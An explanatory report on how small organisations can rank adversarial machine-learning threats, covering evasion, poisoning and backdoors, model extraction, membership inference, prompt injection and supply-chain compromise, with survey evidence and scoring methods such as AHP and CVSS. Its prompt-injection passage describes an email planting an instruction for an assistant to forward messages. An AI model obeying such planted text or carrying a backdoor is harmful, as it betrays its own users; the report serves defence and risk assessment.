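# Ranking adversarial machine learning threats for organisations without security specialists

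## The attacks, and what a risk ranking does

A machine learning system is a program that derives its own rules from examples. Banks use such systems to flag odd payments, email providers use them to catch spam, and small firms increasingly use language models, which produce text, to answer customers. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on these systems and of defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the field from ordinary computer security by its focus on attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based way these systems work. For example, someone who gets data out of a chatbot's database by typing the right sentence into the chatbot has used an adversarial attack, whereas stealing the database password would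 be ordinary hacking. The firm's antivirus software would not stop the adversarial attack.

Nobody can prepare for every attack in the literature. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. A risk ranking orders threats by likelihood and impact, so that an organisation knows which to deal with first.

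Organisations without security specialists most need a ranking of threats and are least able to check one. They also differ in what they can do about a threat. A small software firm may have good developers who have never studied attacks on models. Once somebody tells them what to do, they can change the code, cap the number of queries or take away a chatbot's permissions. A letting agency that rents a chatbot by the month may have no technical staff at all. It can question the supplier, change a setting, switch off a feature or stop renting the chatbot. Many organisations fall between the two, with one IT generalist or an outside contractor. The software firm could act on advice to "sanitise the training data", but the letting agency would not understand it, even if both have the same threat at the top of their list.

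There is a little evidence on what such organisations know. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a research report from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, draws on interviews with five clients of the consultancy Grant Thornton, from insurance, banking and media. Some did not realise that their operations used AI or that this carried security risks. Others knew, but had nobody in-house to assess the risks. Five clients of one consultancy cannot show how common either situation is. Still, a firm that does not know it runs a machine learning system has to find that out before it can use any ranking.

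### Six attacks, and the access each one needs

The easiest way to tell the attacks apart is to ask what the attacker has to be able to touch.

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output, and anyone who can submit an input can attempt it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake login pages that collect passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which required no mathematics. Academic papers mostly study a more refined version, in which the attacker computes a tiny change to the input that changes the model's output. This is easiest when the attacker has full knowledge of the model, but recent methods need only the model's outputs, typically from fewer than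 1,000 queries.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with training data or with the model itself so that the model later misbehaves. In one common form, the backdoor, the model works normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Vassilev and colleagues judge poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but a system that keeps learning from its users gives outsiders that control. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to shift what its spam filter treated as normal mail, so that their later malicious messages would get through. The other real cases in the catalogue, Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, also involved models that updated continuously on what outsiders sent in. A firm that trained a model once, on its own invoices, is much safer from poisoning.

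Model extraction, which some writers call model stealing, means copying a model's behaviour by querying it many times. For example, a competitor of a website that gives instant valuations of used cars could submit thousands of invented cars, record the prices that come back and train its own model on the pairs. It would then have a valuation tool without paying for the sales records behind the original, and it would need only the access that every customer has. The copy will be approximate, since research that Vassilev and colleagues cite rules out an exact one, but it is good enough to compete with. Extraction is also often a step towards another attack, such as evasion, because the attacker can practise on the copy.

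Query access is usually also enough for membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models tend to fit their training examples more closely than new ones, so the attacker runs the record through the model, measures the error, and guesses that the record was in the training data if the error falls below some threshold. The attacker must already hold the record, or something close to it, but membership can itself be the secret. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

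Prompt injection, which affects only language models, is text or other input that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. The weakness is structural because the operator's instructions and the material to be processed reach the model through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. Sometimes the attacker is a user typing into the chat window. In the indirect form, the attacker never accesses the system but plants the text somewhere the model will read it. For example, a manager may use an assistant that reads their email and can send messages. A stranger could send the manager an email containing an instruction to forward certain emails to an outside address. The stranger needs only the manager's email address, and the victim is the assistant's own user.

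The damage a prompt injection can do depends on what the assistant has permission to do. An assistant that can only draft replies, for example, cannot forward messages. Giving a language model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs is called excessive agency. As of March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues had found no defence that stops every injection, and they suggest that designers assume some attacks will succeed if a model is exposed to untrusted text.

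The last attack, supply-chain compromise, is tampering with something the organisation takes from somebody else, such as a ready-made model, a data set or a software library. It overlaps with poisoning, because the organisation often receives a model or data set that has been poisoned. For example, a developer might download a free model that sorts customer reviews into happy and angry, unaware that the uploader has built in a backdoor. The attacker must be a supplier or have access to one, but needs no contact with the victim. Further training by the victim may not remove a backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues report some that survived it. Backdoors are also hard to find by inspection, because nobody can read a model's millions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code.

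### Three positions: training, adapting and buying

Which of these attacks an organisation should worry about depends heavily on where its model came from. Vassilev and colleagues observe that with generative AI (systems that produce text or images), one organisation often collects the data and trains the model while another builds the application. A small organisation has three options: train its own model from its own data, adapt someone else's model by training it further on extra examples, or buy a hosted service, where the model stays on the supplier's computers and the customer sends in questions. Writing instructions for a hosted chatbot still counts as buying.

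The catalogue does not divide the attacks between suppliers and customers, but the access that each attack needs settles most of the division.

| Attack | Trains its own model | Adapts someone else's model | Buys a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Yes, and it can retrain the model | Yes; attacks worked out on the original model may carry over | Yes, but only the supplier can change the model |
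| Poisoning | Yes, through all its training data | Yes, through its own examples and through the original model | Mainly the supplier's problem |
| Model extraction | Yes, if outsiders can query the model | Yes, for whatever its own examples added | Mainly the supplier's problem |
| Membership inference | Yes, if the records are sensitive | Yes, for the records it added | Mainly the supplier's problem |
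| Prompt injection | Only if the model is a language model | Only if the model is a language model | Yes, if a language model reads outsiders' text |
| Supply-chain compromise | Yes, through software libraries and bought-in data | Yes, above all through the original model | The supplier checks its sources; the customer has to trust it |

"The supplier's problem" here means a problem that only the supplier can do much about. The customer may still bear the loss. If a hosted fraud filter misses a doctored document, the customer loses money even if the supplier later improves the filter.

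Two ordinary decisions can also make an attack the customer's concern again. If the customer agrees to let the supplier train on its data, membership inference then concerns the customer's own records. If the customer connects the service to a folder of company documents so that it can look up answers, anyone who can add a document to that folder can steer what the service tells people without altering the supplier's model.

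Adapting an existing model is in some ways the most exposed option, because the organisation inherits the original model's flaws and adds training data of its own that attackers can corrupt or probe. Many organisations also use more than one approach. The used-car site may have trained its own valuation model and rented a chatbot for customer questions, and those two systems need separate rankings.

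### Likelihood, impact and risk

Likelihood is the chance that an attack is tried and succeeds against a given system in a given period. It is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that an attempt works. If there is a 10 per cent chance that anybody attempts a certain attack this year, and an attempt has a 30 per cent chance of working, the likelihood is 3 per cent. Laboratory tests can measure the chance of success but reveal little about the chance of an attempt, which depends on who might try. An assessment should therefore name a threat actor, meaning the person or group assumed to carry out the attack, and state their access and skills. A teenager using the chat window and a former employee who can still open the training folder pose very different threats to the same model.

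Impact is the harm that a successful attack does to the organisation or to others. When customer records leak, much of the harm falls on the customers, so a firm that counts only harm to itself will rank the leak too low.

Risk combines likelihood and impact. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as a measure of how far an event threatens something and how severe the outcome would be. They say the acceptable level of risk depends on the use, so they decline to recommend one. The simplest way to combine likelihood and impact is to multiply them, which gives the average loss to expect in a year.

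An invented online shop faces two threats. People may doctor photographs to fool the model that screens refund claims (evasion), or an attacker's email may get the shop's AI assistant to send out the customer list (prompt injection). All the figures in this example are made up.

| Threat | Likelihood in a year | Impact | Likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctored refund photographs | 60% | £2,000 | £1,200 |
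| Customer list sent out by the assistant | 3% | £80,000 | £2,400 |

The photographs rank far higher on likelihood, but the customer list ranks higher on impact. Multiplying likelihood by impact puts the customer list first.

This ranking is fragile, however. If the likelihood of the leak were 1 per cent instead of 3, the product would fall to £800 and the photographs would rank first. The order changes at 1.5 per cent. A shop with no specialist cannot tell a 1 per cent threat from a 3 per cent one, and it is not obvious that a specialist could either.

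Risk assessments often use scores from 1 to 5 instead of amounts of money, which can also reverse the ranking. If the photographs score 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, and the leak scores 1 and 4, multiplying the scores gives the photographs 8 and the leak 4. The photographs now rank higher because the scale has reduced a fortyfold difference in impact to a twofold one.

Multiplication also treats frequent small losses as equivalent to one rare disaster. If the shop has £50,000 in the bank, it could survive the refund fraud but not the leak, so its owner could sensibly put the leak first even at a 1 per cent chance.

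### Catalogues, general rankings and rankings for one system

People looking for a ranking of attacks often find a catalogue, which names and describes attacks without ranking them. NIST's catalogue sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Each attack has a reference code, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, which doesn't indicate its importance. Vassilev and colleagues, who wrote the catalogue, say they deliberately leave aside how organisations should make decisions in light of the attacks. Their March 2025 edition was still the current one on NIST's website in early December 2026, with a June 2025 notice that the index of attacks will be corrected.

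The other large catalogue is ATLAS, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains on the model of ATT&CK, its older catalogue of hacking methods. ATLAS lists tactics, which are an attacker's goals at a given stage, and under each tactic the techniques for achieving it. It draws on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams, and includes case studies. MITRE (2023) highlights one in which an attack on a tax authority's facial recognition system led to losses of over $77 million.

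ATLAS changes much faster than NIST's catalogue, and its current version is hard to identify. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), version 5.0.0, released in September 2025, had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reported a move to monthly releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a joint project with companies. By August 2026 the training body EC-Council listed 170 techniques and 57 case studies. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, since techniques and sub-techniques together already came to 112 the year before. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey from September, cites ATLAS as "version 2026.01", which does not fit the older numbering. When relying on ATLAS, it therefore helps to record the date on which it was read.

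The maturity levels in ATLAS are easy to misread as a risk ranking. Each technique has had one since September 2025, and Cunningham and Dotter recommend using the website's maturity filter to help set priorities. MITRE defines maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. For instance, "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research setting. Maturity is relevant to how likely an attack is, but it does not cover the attack's impact or whether the reader's own system is vulnerable to it.

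A general ranking orders threats for a whole class of systems. The best-known are the Top 10 lists from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* dates OWASP's list for agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with tools, to December 2025, and OWASP's 2026 ranking combines incident records with a vote. These lists are free and take ten minutes to read, but their order suits a typical organisation, not any particular one. If the used-car site had never rented that chatbot, prompt injection could top every list and still be irrelevant to it, while model extraction, which threatens the one thing it sells, might not appear.

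A ranking for one system is based on who can send the system inputs, what data went into it, what it can do by itself and how much harm a failure would do. Only this kind of ranking can identify extraction as a threat the used-car site should worry about. But it requires estimates of likelihood and impact, which the organisation has nobody to make. FRAME, a questionnaire that ranks attacks for one system, is an attempt to avoid this problem by having the organisation answer questions about the system instead.

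## Surveys and interviews: what organisations fear and what they can do

Since at least 2020, researchers have asked organisations that run machine learning systems which attacks worry them. The answers are poor evidence of which attacks are likely, but fairly good evidence of who is available to deal with attacks and what those people misunderstand.

### The vote for poisoning

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020). Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees and ten were small or medium-sized businesses. The researchers spoke to the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. They went through a list of eleven attacks and asked which would affect the organisation most.

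| Attack | Votes |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing (extraction) | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers) | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered for evasion) | 2 |
| Supply chain, and four other attacks | 0 each |

The votes add up to 29, although 28 organisations had one vote each. The paper's table of sectors also adds up to 29, so perhaps one organisation was counted twice. The error is small, but the vote counts are so low that if two organisations had chosen model stealing instead of poisoning, the two attacks would have tied for first place.

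Supply-chain attacks received no votes, which seems odd because 26 of the 28 organisations built their systems with existing toolkits or rented services. But each organisation had only one vote, so an attack that all of them ranked second would also have received none. The options also overlapped: Kumar and colleagues cite the same paper as their example of both a backdoored model and a supply-chain attack, so some of the four votes for backdoors could as easily have gone to the supply chain.

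More importantly, the vote covered only impact, and a risk ranking also needs likelihood. An organisation could name poisoning as the attack that would hurt it most while thinking that nobody would ever try it.

Poisoning may have ranked first because of publicity. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it caught businesses' attention because of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016. One financial technology firm, which used machine learning to suggest products to customers, mentioned Tay when explaining its choice. But Tay's failure was not much of a guide to the firm's risk unless the firm's model also kept learning from strangers.

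Only 5 of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, so most were also choosing from a list that an interviewer had just explained to them. The sample was not typical either, since ten were cybersecurity firms, none were startups, and all had relatively mature machine learning projects. An organisation with less experience, such as a letting agency that rents a chatbot, would probably have known even less.

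The same interviews give better evidence of what the organisations could do. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems and wanted guidance. (The paper's introduction gives this as 25 out of 28, apparently by mistake.) Only six organisations, all large or governmental, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and attacks on models looked "futuristic".

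### What practitioners had met

Asking people what has already happened to them should be more reliable than asking what they fear. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners about both. Of these, 22 per cent worked in organisations with fewer than 50 employees. Twenty-four respondents (17.3 per cent) said they had encountered a "circumvention" of their AI systems.

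Only five of these 24 respondents described attacks on a machine learning system, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Two of the evasion cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anybody had caused them on purpose. Of the other 19 respondents, nine gave no usable detail, six described data breaches that may have had nothing to do with machine learning, and four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

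This leaves three cases out of 139, or about 2 per cent. In one, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. In another, workers hired to label training data, fearing that automation would replace them, stalled or sabotaged the labelling. For the third, the respondent wrote only that somebody had retrained systems to give false outputs. The job seekers and labellers had ordinary access and needed no mathematics, much like the criminals who cropped and blurred phishing pages.

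The two per cent figure is not a likelihood, though, because the question set no time limit and the answers cannot be turned into a yearly rate. Victims may not notice a successful attack, and employers may not let them talk about it. The estimate could be too high or too low by a wide margin.

Official surveys have not filled the gap in data on attacks against AI systems. The largest recent one in the UK is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Home Office. It is based on interviews with 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Of these businesses, 38 per cent had experienced phishing in the previous year, but the survey's list of incident types does not include attacks on AI systems. If a malicious email made a firm's AI assistant send out the customer list, and the firm found out, it would have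 to report the incident as unauthorised access or "other".

For DSIT's earlier *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), interviewers telephoned 350 businesses that used or planned to use AI. Among those that had paid somebody else to develop their AI, 4 per cent reported a breach as a result of it and 11 per cent had found a vulnerability without being breached. Only about 35 businesses were in this group, so the 4 per cent represents one or two firms, which is too few to use in a calculation of likelihood.

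### Why people call an attack relevant

Before mentioning any attack, Grosse and colleagues asked an open question about the most pressing security challenge. They sorted the replies into themes, sometimes more than one per reply. Data came up 52 times (often just as "data security" or "data leak"), ordinary computer security 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times. Seven people named poisoning, three named evasion and one named model stealing.

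The researchers then described individual attacks in two sentences each, without naming them, and asked how relevant each was and why. Poisoning again caused the most concern.

| Attack | Most common reason for calling it relevant | Most common reason for calling it irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | It matters for what the system does (10 replies) | Outsiders cannot reach the training data (14) |
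| Evasion | It would make the model perform worse (11) | Attackers cannot reach the inputs (11) |
| Membership inference | It would be a data breach (21) | It does not matter for this use (10) |
| Model stealing | The firm would lose intellectual property (8) | It does not matter for this use (13) |

Respondents who took an attack seriously tended to talk about the harm it could do, while those who dismissed it often talked about the access an attacker would need. Two firms with identical systems could therefore give opposite ratings because one respondent was thinking about impact and the other about likelihood.

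A small organisation can use the respondents' reasons even if it ignores their ratings, because it can check without a specialist whether many of those reasons apply to it. One respondent dismissed poisoning because the training data came from the organisation's own clinical studies. Others dismissed model stealing because outsiders could not query their models, or because they replaced the models so often that a copy would soon be worthless. Outsiders can query the used-car valuation site's model, so the site could not dismiss model stealing for lack of access.

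Some of the reasons were wrong. Five people dismissed evasion by pointing to the quality of their training data, which doesn't affect whether somebody can doctor an input later. But ignorance may not explain all of the low concern. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a study of how firms use AI in practice, offers another explanation: companies give outsiders little access to their models, so there may be little to attack.

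That explanation does not apply to a chatbot on a public website, which anyone can access. The lists of attacks in both surveys also predate the spread of such chatbots. Kumar and colleagues did not include prompt injection among their eleven attacks, and Grosse and colleagues took their attacks from the top of that list. Neither survey therefore provides evidence about prompt injection, the attack that matters most to many organisations that buy a hosted language model.

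### Knowledge changes the answers

Practitioners cannot rank attacks they have never heard of, and many have not heard of the common ones. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites a survey by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of machine learning practitioners rated security as important or very important. Yet 24 per cent had not heard of any of four attack types: inversion, evasion, impersonation and poisoning.

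Describing the attacks first, as Grosse and colleagues did, only partly solves the problem. Their questionnaire included a made-up attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Some respondents reported high concern about it, so a plausible description is evidently enough to frighten some people. But the ratings are not just noise, because respondents on the whole rated the made-up attack well below the real ones.

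The 40 respondents who said they knew about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about the real attacks than the other 99, but no more concerned about the made-up one. They also reported more protective measures. They were not significantly more likely to have encountered an attack, so experience does not obviously explain their concern. Grosse and colleagues could not tell whether knowledge causes concern or concern leads people to read about attacks. General knowledge of machine learning was associated with greater concern about only two attacks, evasion and membership inference.

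A much smaller study had a similar result. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and found that a background in security was associated with concern about attacks on models, whereas a background in machine learning was not. With only 12 people, this is very weak evidence. The p-value, the probability of seeing a link at least that strong if there were none, was 0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for work experience in machine learning. Researchers usually require it to be below 0.05, and one different answer might have put both values on the same side of that threshold.

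So the result of a vote depends on who votes. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, people at IT security companies rated backdoors, evasion and membership inference as more relevant than everyone else did, but no feature of an organisation, including its field and size, predicted whether it had experienced an attack. The 18 respondents from healthcare were no more worried than others about membership inference, even though patient records are the standard example of data that it exposes. The researchers warn that the healthcare comparison may have been too small to detect a difference. A poll of security companies and a poll of hospitals would produce different rankings, and neither would necessarily match the attacks that either group faces. The same caution applies to OWASP's practitioner vote.

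Recruitment can bias a sample further. Grosse and colleagues found participants through their own contacts and through online communities, one of them devoted to a toolkit for testing models against attacks. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had never encountered the topic or thought it irrelevant to their field, so the sample left out people whose organisations could most use a ranking.

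News also strongly influences organisations' thinking about security. In the interviews that accompanied the 2025/2026 breaches survey, organisations of every type and size mentioned, unprompted, reports of large attacks that had shaped their internal discussions. One large property company cited the attacks on British retailers. Although such reports are a reasonable basis for deciding that security deserves attention, they are a poor guide to whether to prioritise poisoning or prompt injection.

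General worry is too widespread to help with that choice. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public-sector workers in several countries, found that more than 70 per cent of both AI users and non-users were concerned about the security and privacy of AI systems. More than half of respondents also said there was too little guidance, which is a more specific problem that someone could fix.

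### Who is there to act

Surveys are more reliable about people's own jobs, tools and suppliers, but the best-known interviews were with large organisations. The five Grant Thornton clients interviewed for the 2024 study by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology came from a group of organisations with between 1,000 and more than 20,000 employees each. The researchers had invited 17 organisations, but most dropped out for lack of time or because of internal policies. Only one of the five clients, a global bank, had deployed its own AI system.

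Several interviewees were heads of security. A health insurer and a pension fund manager had approached specialist startups for help, realised they could not judge whether the startups' products worked, and turned to academics for advice. An office manager would have little chance of judging such products if a pension fund's head of security cannot. None of the five clients had a plan for responding to an attack on an AI system.

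In small firms, an office manager is often in charge of cyber security. DSIT and the Home Office asked to speak to the person most responsible for it in each business. In micro businesses (one to nine employees), 22 per cent of these people were chief executives, 16 per cent were owners and only 3 per cent had an IT job. In small businesses (10 to 49 employees), the most common title was general or office manager, at 26 per cent. Outside help is common, but training and supplier checks are not.

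| | Micro (1–9 staff) | Small (10–49) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an outside cyber security provider | 44% | 64% | 42% |
| Trained staff in cyber security in the past year | 14% | 33% | 84% |
| Reviewed the security risks from its immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 48% |

The outside provider may be the only person involved who has any security training, but may still not know about attacks on models. The survey did not cover whether providers have this knowledge.

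Research elsewhere fits this pattern, although it concerns cyber security in general. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which draws on 21 interviews with small-business decision-makers and a survey of 322, describes firms with limited budgets and no dedicated security team. In *Human Factors in Cybersecurity in Icelandic Small and Medium-sized Enterprises* (2026), 37 per cent of respondents said their organisation never carried out any security audit. Most nevertheless felt at least somewhat protected against the internal threats on the questionnaire, but were less confident about software that employees use without permission.

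Figures on AI use can also miss unapproved software. For DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, interviewers telephoned the person responsible for technology at 3,500 UK businesses with at least five employees, between February and May 2025. They found that 16 per cent of businesses used AI, and 14 per cent of those with five to nine employees. The person interviewed may not have known if a member of staff was pasting customer emails into a free chatbot. The later breaches survey found that 21 per cent of businesses had adopted some AI tools, but it covered different businesses and used a different question, so the gap between the two figures does not measure growth.

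Of the businesses with AI, 85 per cent used it to process or generate language, and 71 per cent of these language users had bought a ready-made product. Only 14 per cent had developed or adapted one in-house. Even among users of machine learning in the narrower sense, such as forecasting, more than half had bought it. Most small organisations that use AI therefore buy it. The 2020 vote came from organisations that mostly built their own models, which is another reason not to use its ranking.

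In follow-up interviews, DSIT's researchers found that organisations already using AI were often unclear about the underlying technology, and very few could explain how AI agents work. In spring 2025, 7 per cent of the businesses with AI said they used agents. The real share may have been higher, since a manager who cannot define an agent may not notice when a supplier adds one to the email program. That manager could answer a question about excessive agency only if somebody rephrased it in plain terms, such as "can this tool send emails without asking you?"

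In the 2025/2026 breaches survey, 24 per cent of businesses that used AI, were adopting it or were considering it had security practices for AI risks. Another 38 per cent planned to introduce some within a year, and 31 per cent had no plans. In the 2024 survey of 350 businesses, 40 per cent of AI users had such practices, compared with 31 per cent of the micro businesses among them. The difference between the two surveys is not evidence of a decline, because the 2024 figure leaves out firms that were only considering AI and comes from a sample that DSIT calls unrepresentative.

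It's also unclear what some of those practices involved. When the 2024 interviewers asked the businesses that had or planned AI security practices to describe them, 29 per cent could not. The most common answer, at 27 per cent, was "firewalls for AI". The survey doesn't show whether people meant products that inspect what goes into a language model or ordinary network firewalls, which don't. Kakkad and colleagues cite earlier interviews by Bieringer and colleagues, in which practitioners at small companies conflated attacks on models with ordinary security threats.

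The most persistent misunderstanding is that suppliers have already taken care of security. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues found security analysts who assumed that popular machine learning toolkits were hardened against attacks because large companies had released them. Some organisations that rented machine learning services expected the provider to handle security. Five years later, 38 per cent of businesses in the UK breaches survey said that security was not a major concern when they bought software because they bought from established companies. Yet when DSIT asked businesses in 2024 which security features they expected AI companies to build in, 39 per cent said none in particular and 33 per cent did not know. Among micro businesses, 47 per cent said none in particular. Many small firms seem to leave security to the supplier without knowing what to ask for.

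## Expert judgement: pairwise comparison and severity scores

Someone who votes for poisoning as the worst attack does not reveal how they weighed its harm against the difficulty of carrying it out. Researchers can learn this by asking specialists a series of smaller questions and combining the answers with a formula. An organisation without specialists can then use the result, but it is still opinion, and the formula adds assumptions that are easy to miss.

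### Comparing two things at a time

People struggle to give each of ten things a score out of 100, but they can usually say which of two is worse. The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, builds on this. An expert compares items two at a time, saying which counts for more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (an extreme difference). The method then converts these comparisons into weights that add up to 1.

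In an invented example, an expert judges that a bank's fraud model file is three times as hard for an attacker to get as the model's training data and five times as hard to get as query access to the model.

| | Model file | Training data | Queries | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Training data | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Queries | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.10 |

The weights are found by multiplying the three numbers in each row, taking the cube root, and dividing it by the total of the cube roots. The top row gives 1 × 3 × 5 = 15, whose cube root is 2.47. The three cube roots total 3.87, so the model file's weight is 2.47 ÷ 3.87, or 0.64.

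The expert's answers are slightly inconsistent. If the model file is three times as hard to get as the training data, and the training data three times as hard to get as query access, the file should be nine times as hard to get as query access, but the expert said five. The consistency ratio measures this kind of inconsistency. The calculation starts from the table's principal eigenvalue, which is exactly 3 for a perfectly consistent table of three items and larger for any other. Here it is 3.04. Subtracting 3 and dividing by 2 (one less than the number of items) gives about 0.02. Dividing that by 0.58, the average of the same quantity for tables of this size filled in at random, gives a ratio of about 0.03.

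The usual limit is 0.1, so this expert's answers are acceptable. If the expert had said three instead of five, the ratio would have been 0.12, and the expert would have had to reconsider their answers.

The ratio does not show whether the expert is right. An expert who got every comparison backwards, and so thought query access was the hardest thing to obtain, would have the same ratio of 0.03, but with the weights in reverse order.

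The number of pairs also grows quickly. Twenty items make 190 pairs, more than most experts would be willing to compare. The "hierarchy" in the name refers to grouping the items to reduce this number. If the researcher sorts the twenty items into four groups of five, the expert compares items only within each group and then compares the groups, which takes 46 comparisons.

### Eight experts rank the attacks

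In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) used this process to give attacks a severity score, a number calculated with a fixed formula. They sorted the factors that affect severity into four groups: what the attacker needs (access and knowledge), and the attack's impact, complexity and performance. Eight experts in adversarial machine learning and cyber security then filled in a questionnaire. One question was whether it is harder for an attacker to obtain data resembling the training data or to tamper with what a sensor records.

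The experts considered access to the model file the hardest thing for an attacker to obtain, and sensor access and lookalike data easy to obtain. They thought it was easier to learn about a model or its data than to get hold of them. They rated tampering and leaks as more severe than making a system unavailable. Overall, what the attacker needs carried the most weight, ahead of impact and success rate.

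Two forms of evasion and one form of model extraction therefore ranked as the most severe attacks. In the first form of evasion, the attacker sees only the model's decisions and keeps adjusting an input until the decision changes. In the second, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data and practises the attack on it. None of the three attacks requires inside access. Poisoning scored relatively low despite its impact, because the attacker must be able to write to the training data.

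This nearly reverses the vote in Microsoft's survey of 28 organisations, in which poisoning came first and evasion received two votes. The two results are compatible because the organisations voted on impact alone, while the experts' weights gave higher scores to attacks that are easy to attempt. But the reason for poisoning's low score does not apply to systems that keep learning from data supplied by outsiders, such as Gmail's spam filter.

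The eight experts largely agreed with one another. Bitton and colleagues measured their agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and obtained 0.75, where they count anything above 0.6 as strong. However, specialists who have read the same papers may well share the same mistakes. All eight also finished below the consistency limit, but only because anyone who exceeded it was asked to revise their answers.

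The researchers then used severity to compare whole routes into a system. They extended MulVAL, a program that maps how an intruder could move through a network, to cover attacks on models. They demonstrated this on a made-up company with a prediction service on the internet and a model that retrains every hour. On one route, the attacker queries the service until an altered input gets through. On the other, the attacker breaks into the web server, uses it to reach the database, and poisons the training data there.

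| Route | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion through queries | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Poisoning through the web server | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

Poisoning does twice the harm in this example but needs three steps to succeed, so the company should block the evasion route first. A small firm can roughly compare routes by counting the things that have to go wrong before an attack works.

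The figures are less reliable. The values 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 are not based on counts of attacks. They come from an older scoring system for software flaws, where they represent how complicated an attack is. The paper's formula also assigns 0.71 to attacks with low performance, while its example assigns them 0.35. The example makes more sense, so the formula is probably a misprint. With the formula as printed, both routes would get 0.20 and there would be no clear winner.

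### How CVSS turns answers into a score

The older system is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the most widely used way to rate flaws in ordinary software. Its designers set the weights in advance, so the person scoring a flaw only picks answers from a list. Scores run from 0 to 10. Those below 4.0 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

In *LLM in the Middle*, a systematic review of attacks on language models, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) scored 52 threats with CVSS version 3.1. One was instruction manipulation, in which a user enters text that gets the model to break its rules. Their ratings for this threat are below, with the value that the CVSS specification assigns to each.

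| Question | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | Low, such as an ordinary account | 0.62 |
| Does another user have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
| How much confidentiality is lost? | Low | 0.22 |
| How much integrity is lost? | High | 0.56 |
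| How much availability is lost? | Low | 0.22 |

Which version of the formula applies depends on an eighth question, whether the damage spreads to other systems. Here the answer was no. The first four values give exploitability (how easy the attack is): 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.8. The last three give impact: 6.42 × (1 − 0.78 × 0.44 × 0.78) = 4.7, where each number multiplied inside the brackets is 1 minus a value from the table. CVSS adds the two results and rounds up, giving 7.6, a high score.

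Because the formula adds exploitability to impact instead of multiplying them, a very damaging attack can get a medium score even if it is almost impossible to carry out. The questions also don't cover who would want to attack, so a severity score gives little information about how likely an attack is.

CVSS is also poor at distinguishing between attacks on language models. Nine of the 52 threats, all of them ways of prompting a model to break its rules, received identical answers and so each scored 7.6. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) cites research by Bahar and Wazan, who also found that answers vary too little when raters apply CVSS 3.1 to individual attacks on language models.

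One solution is a more specialised scale. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the rating is based on the capabilities the attacker gains, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy.

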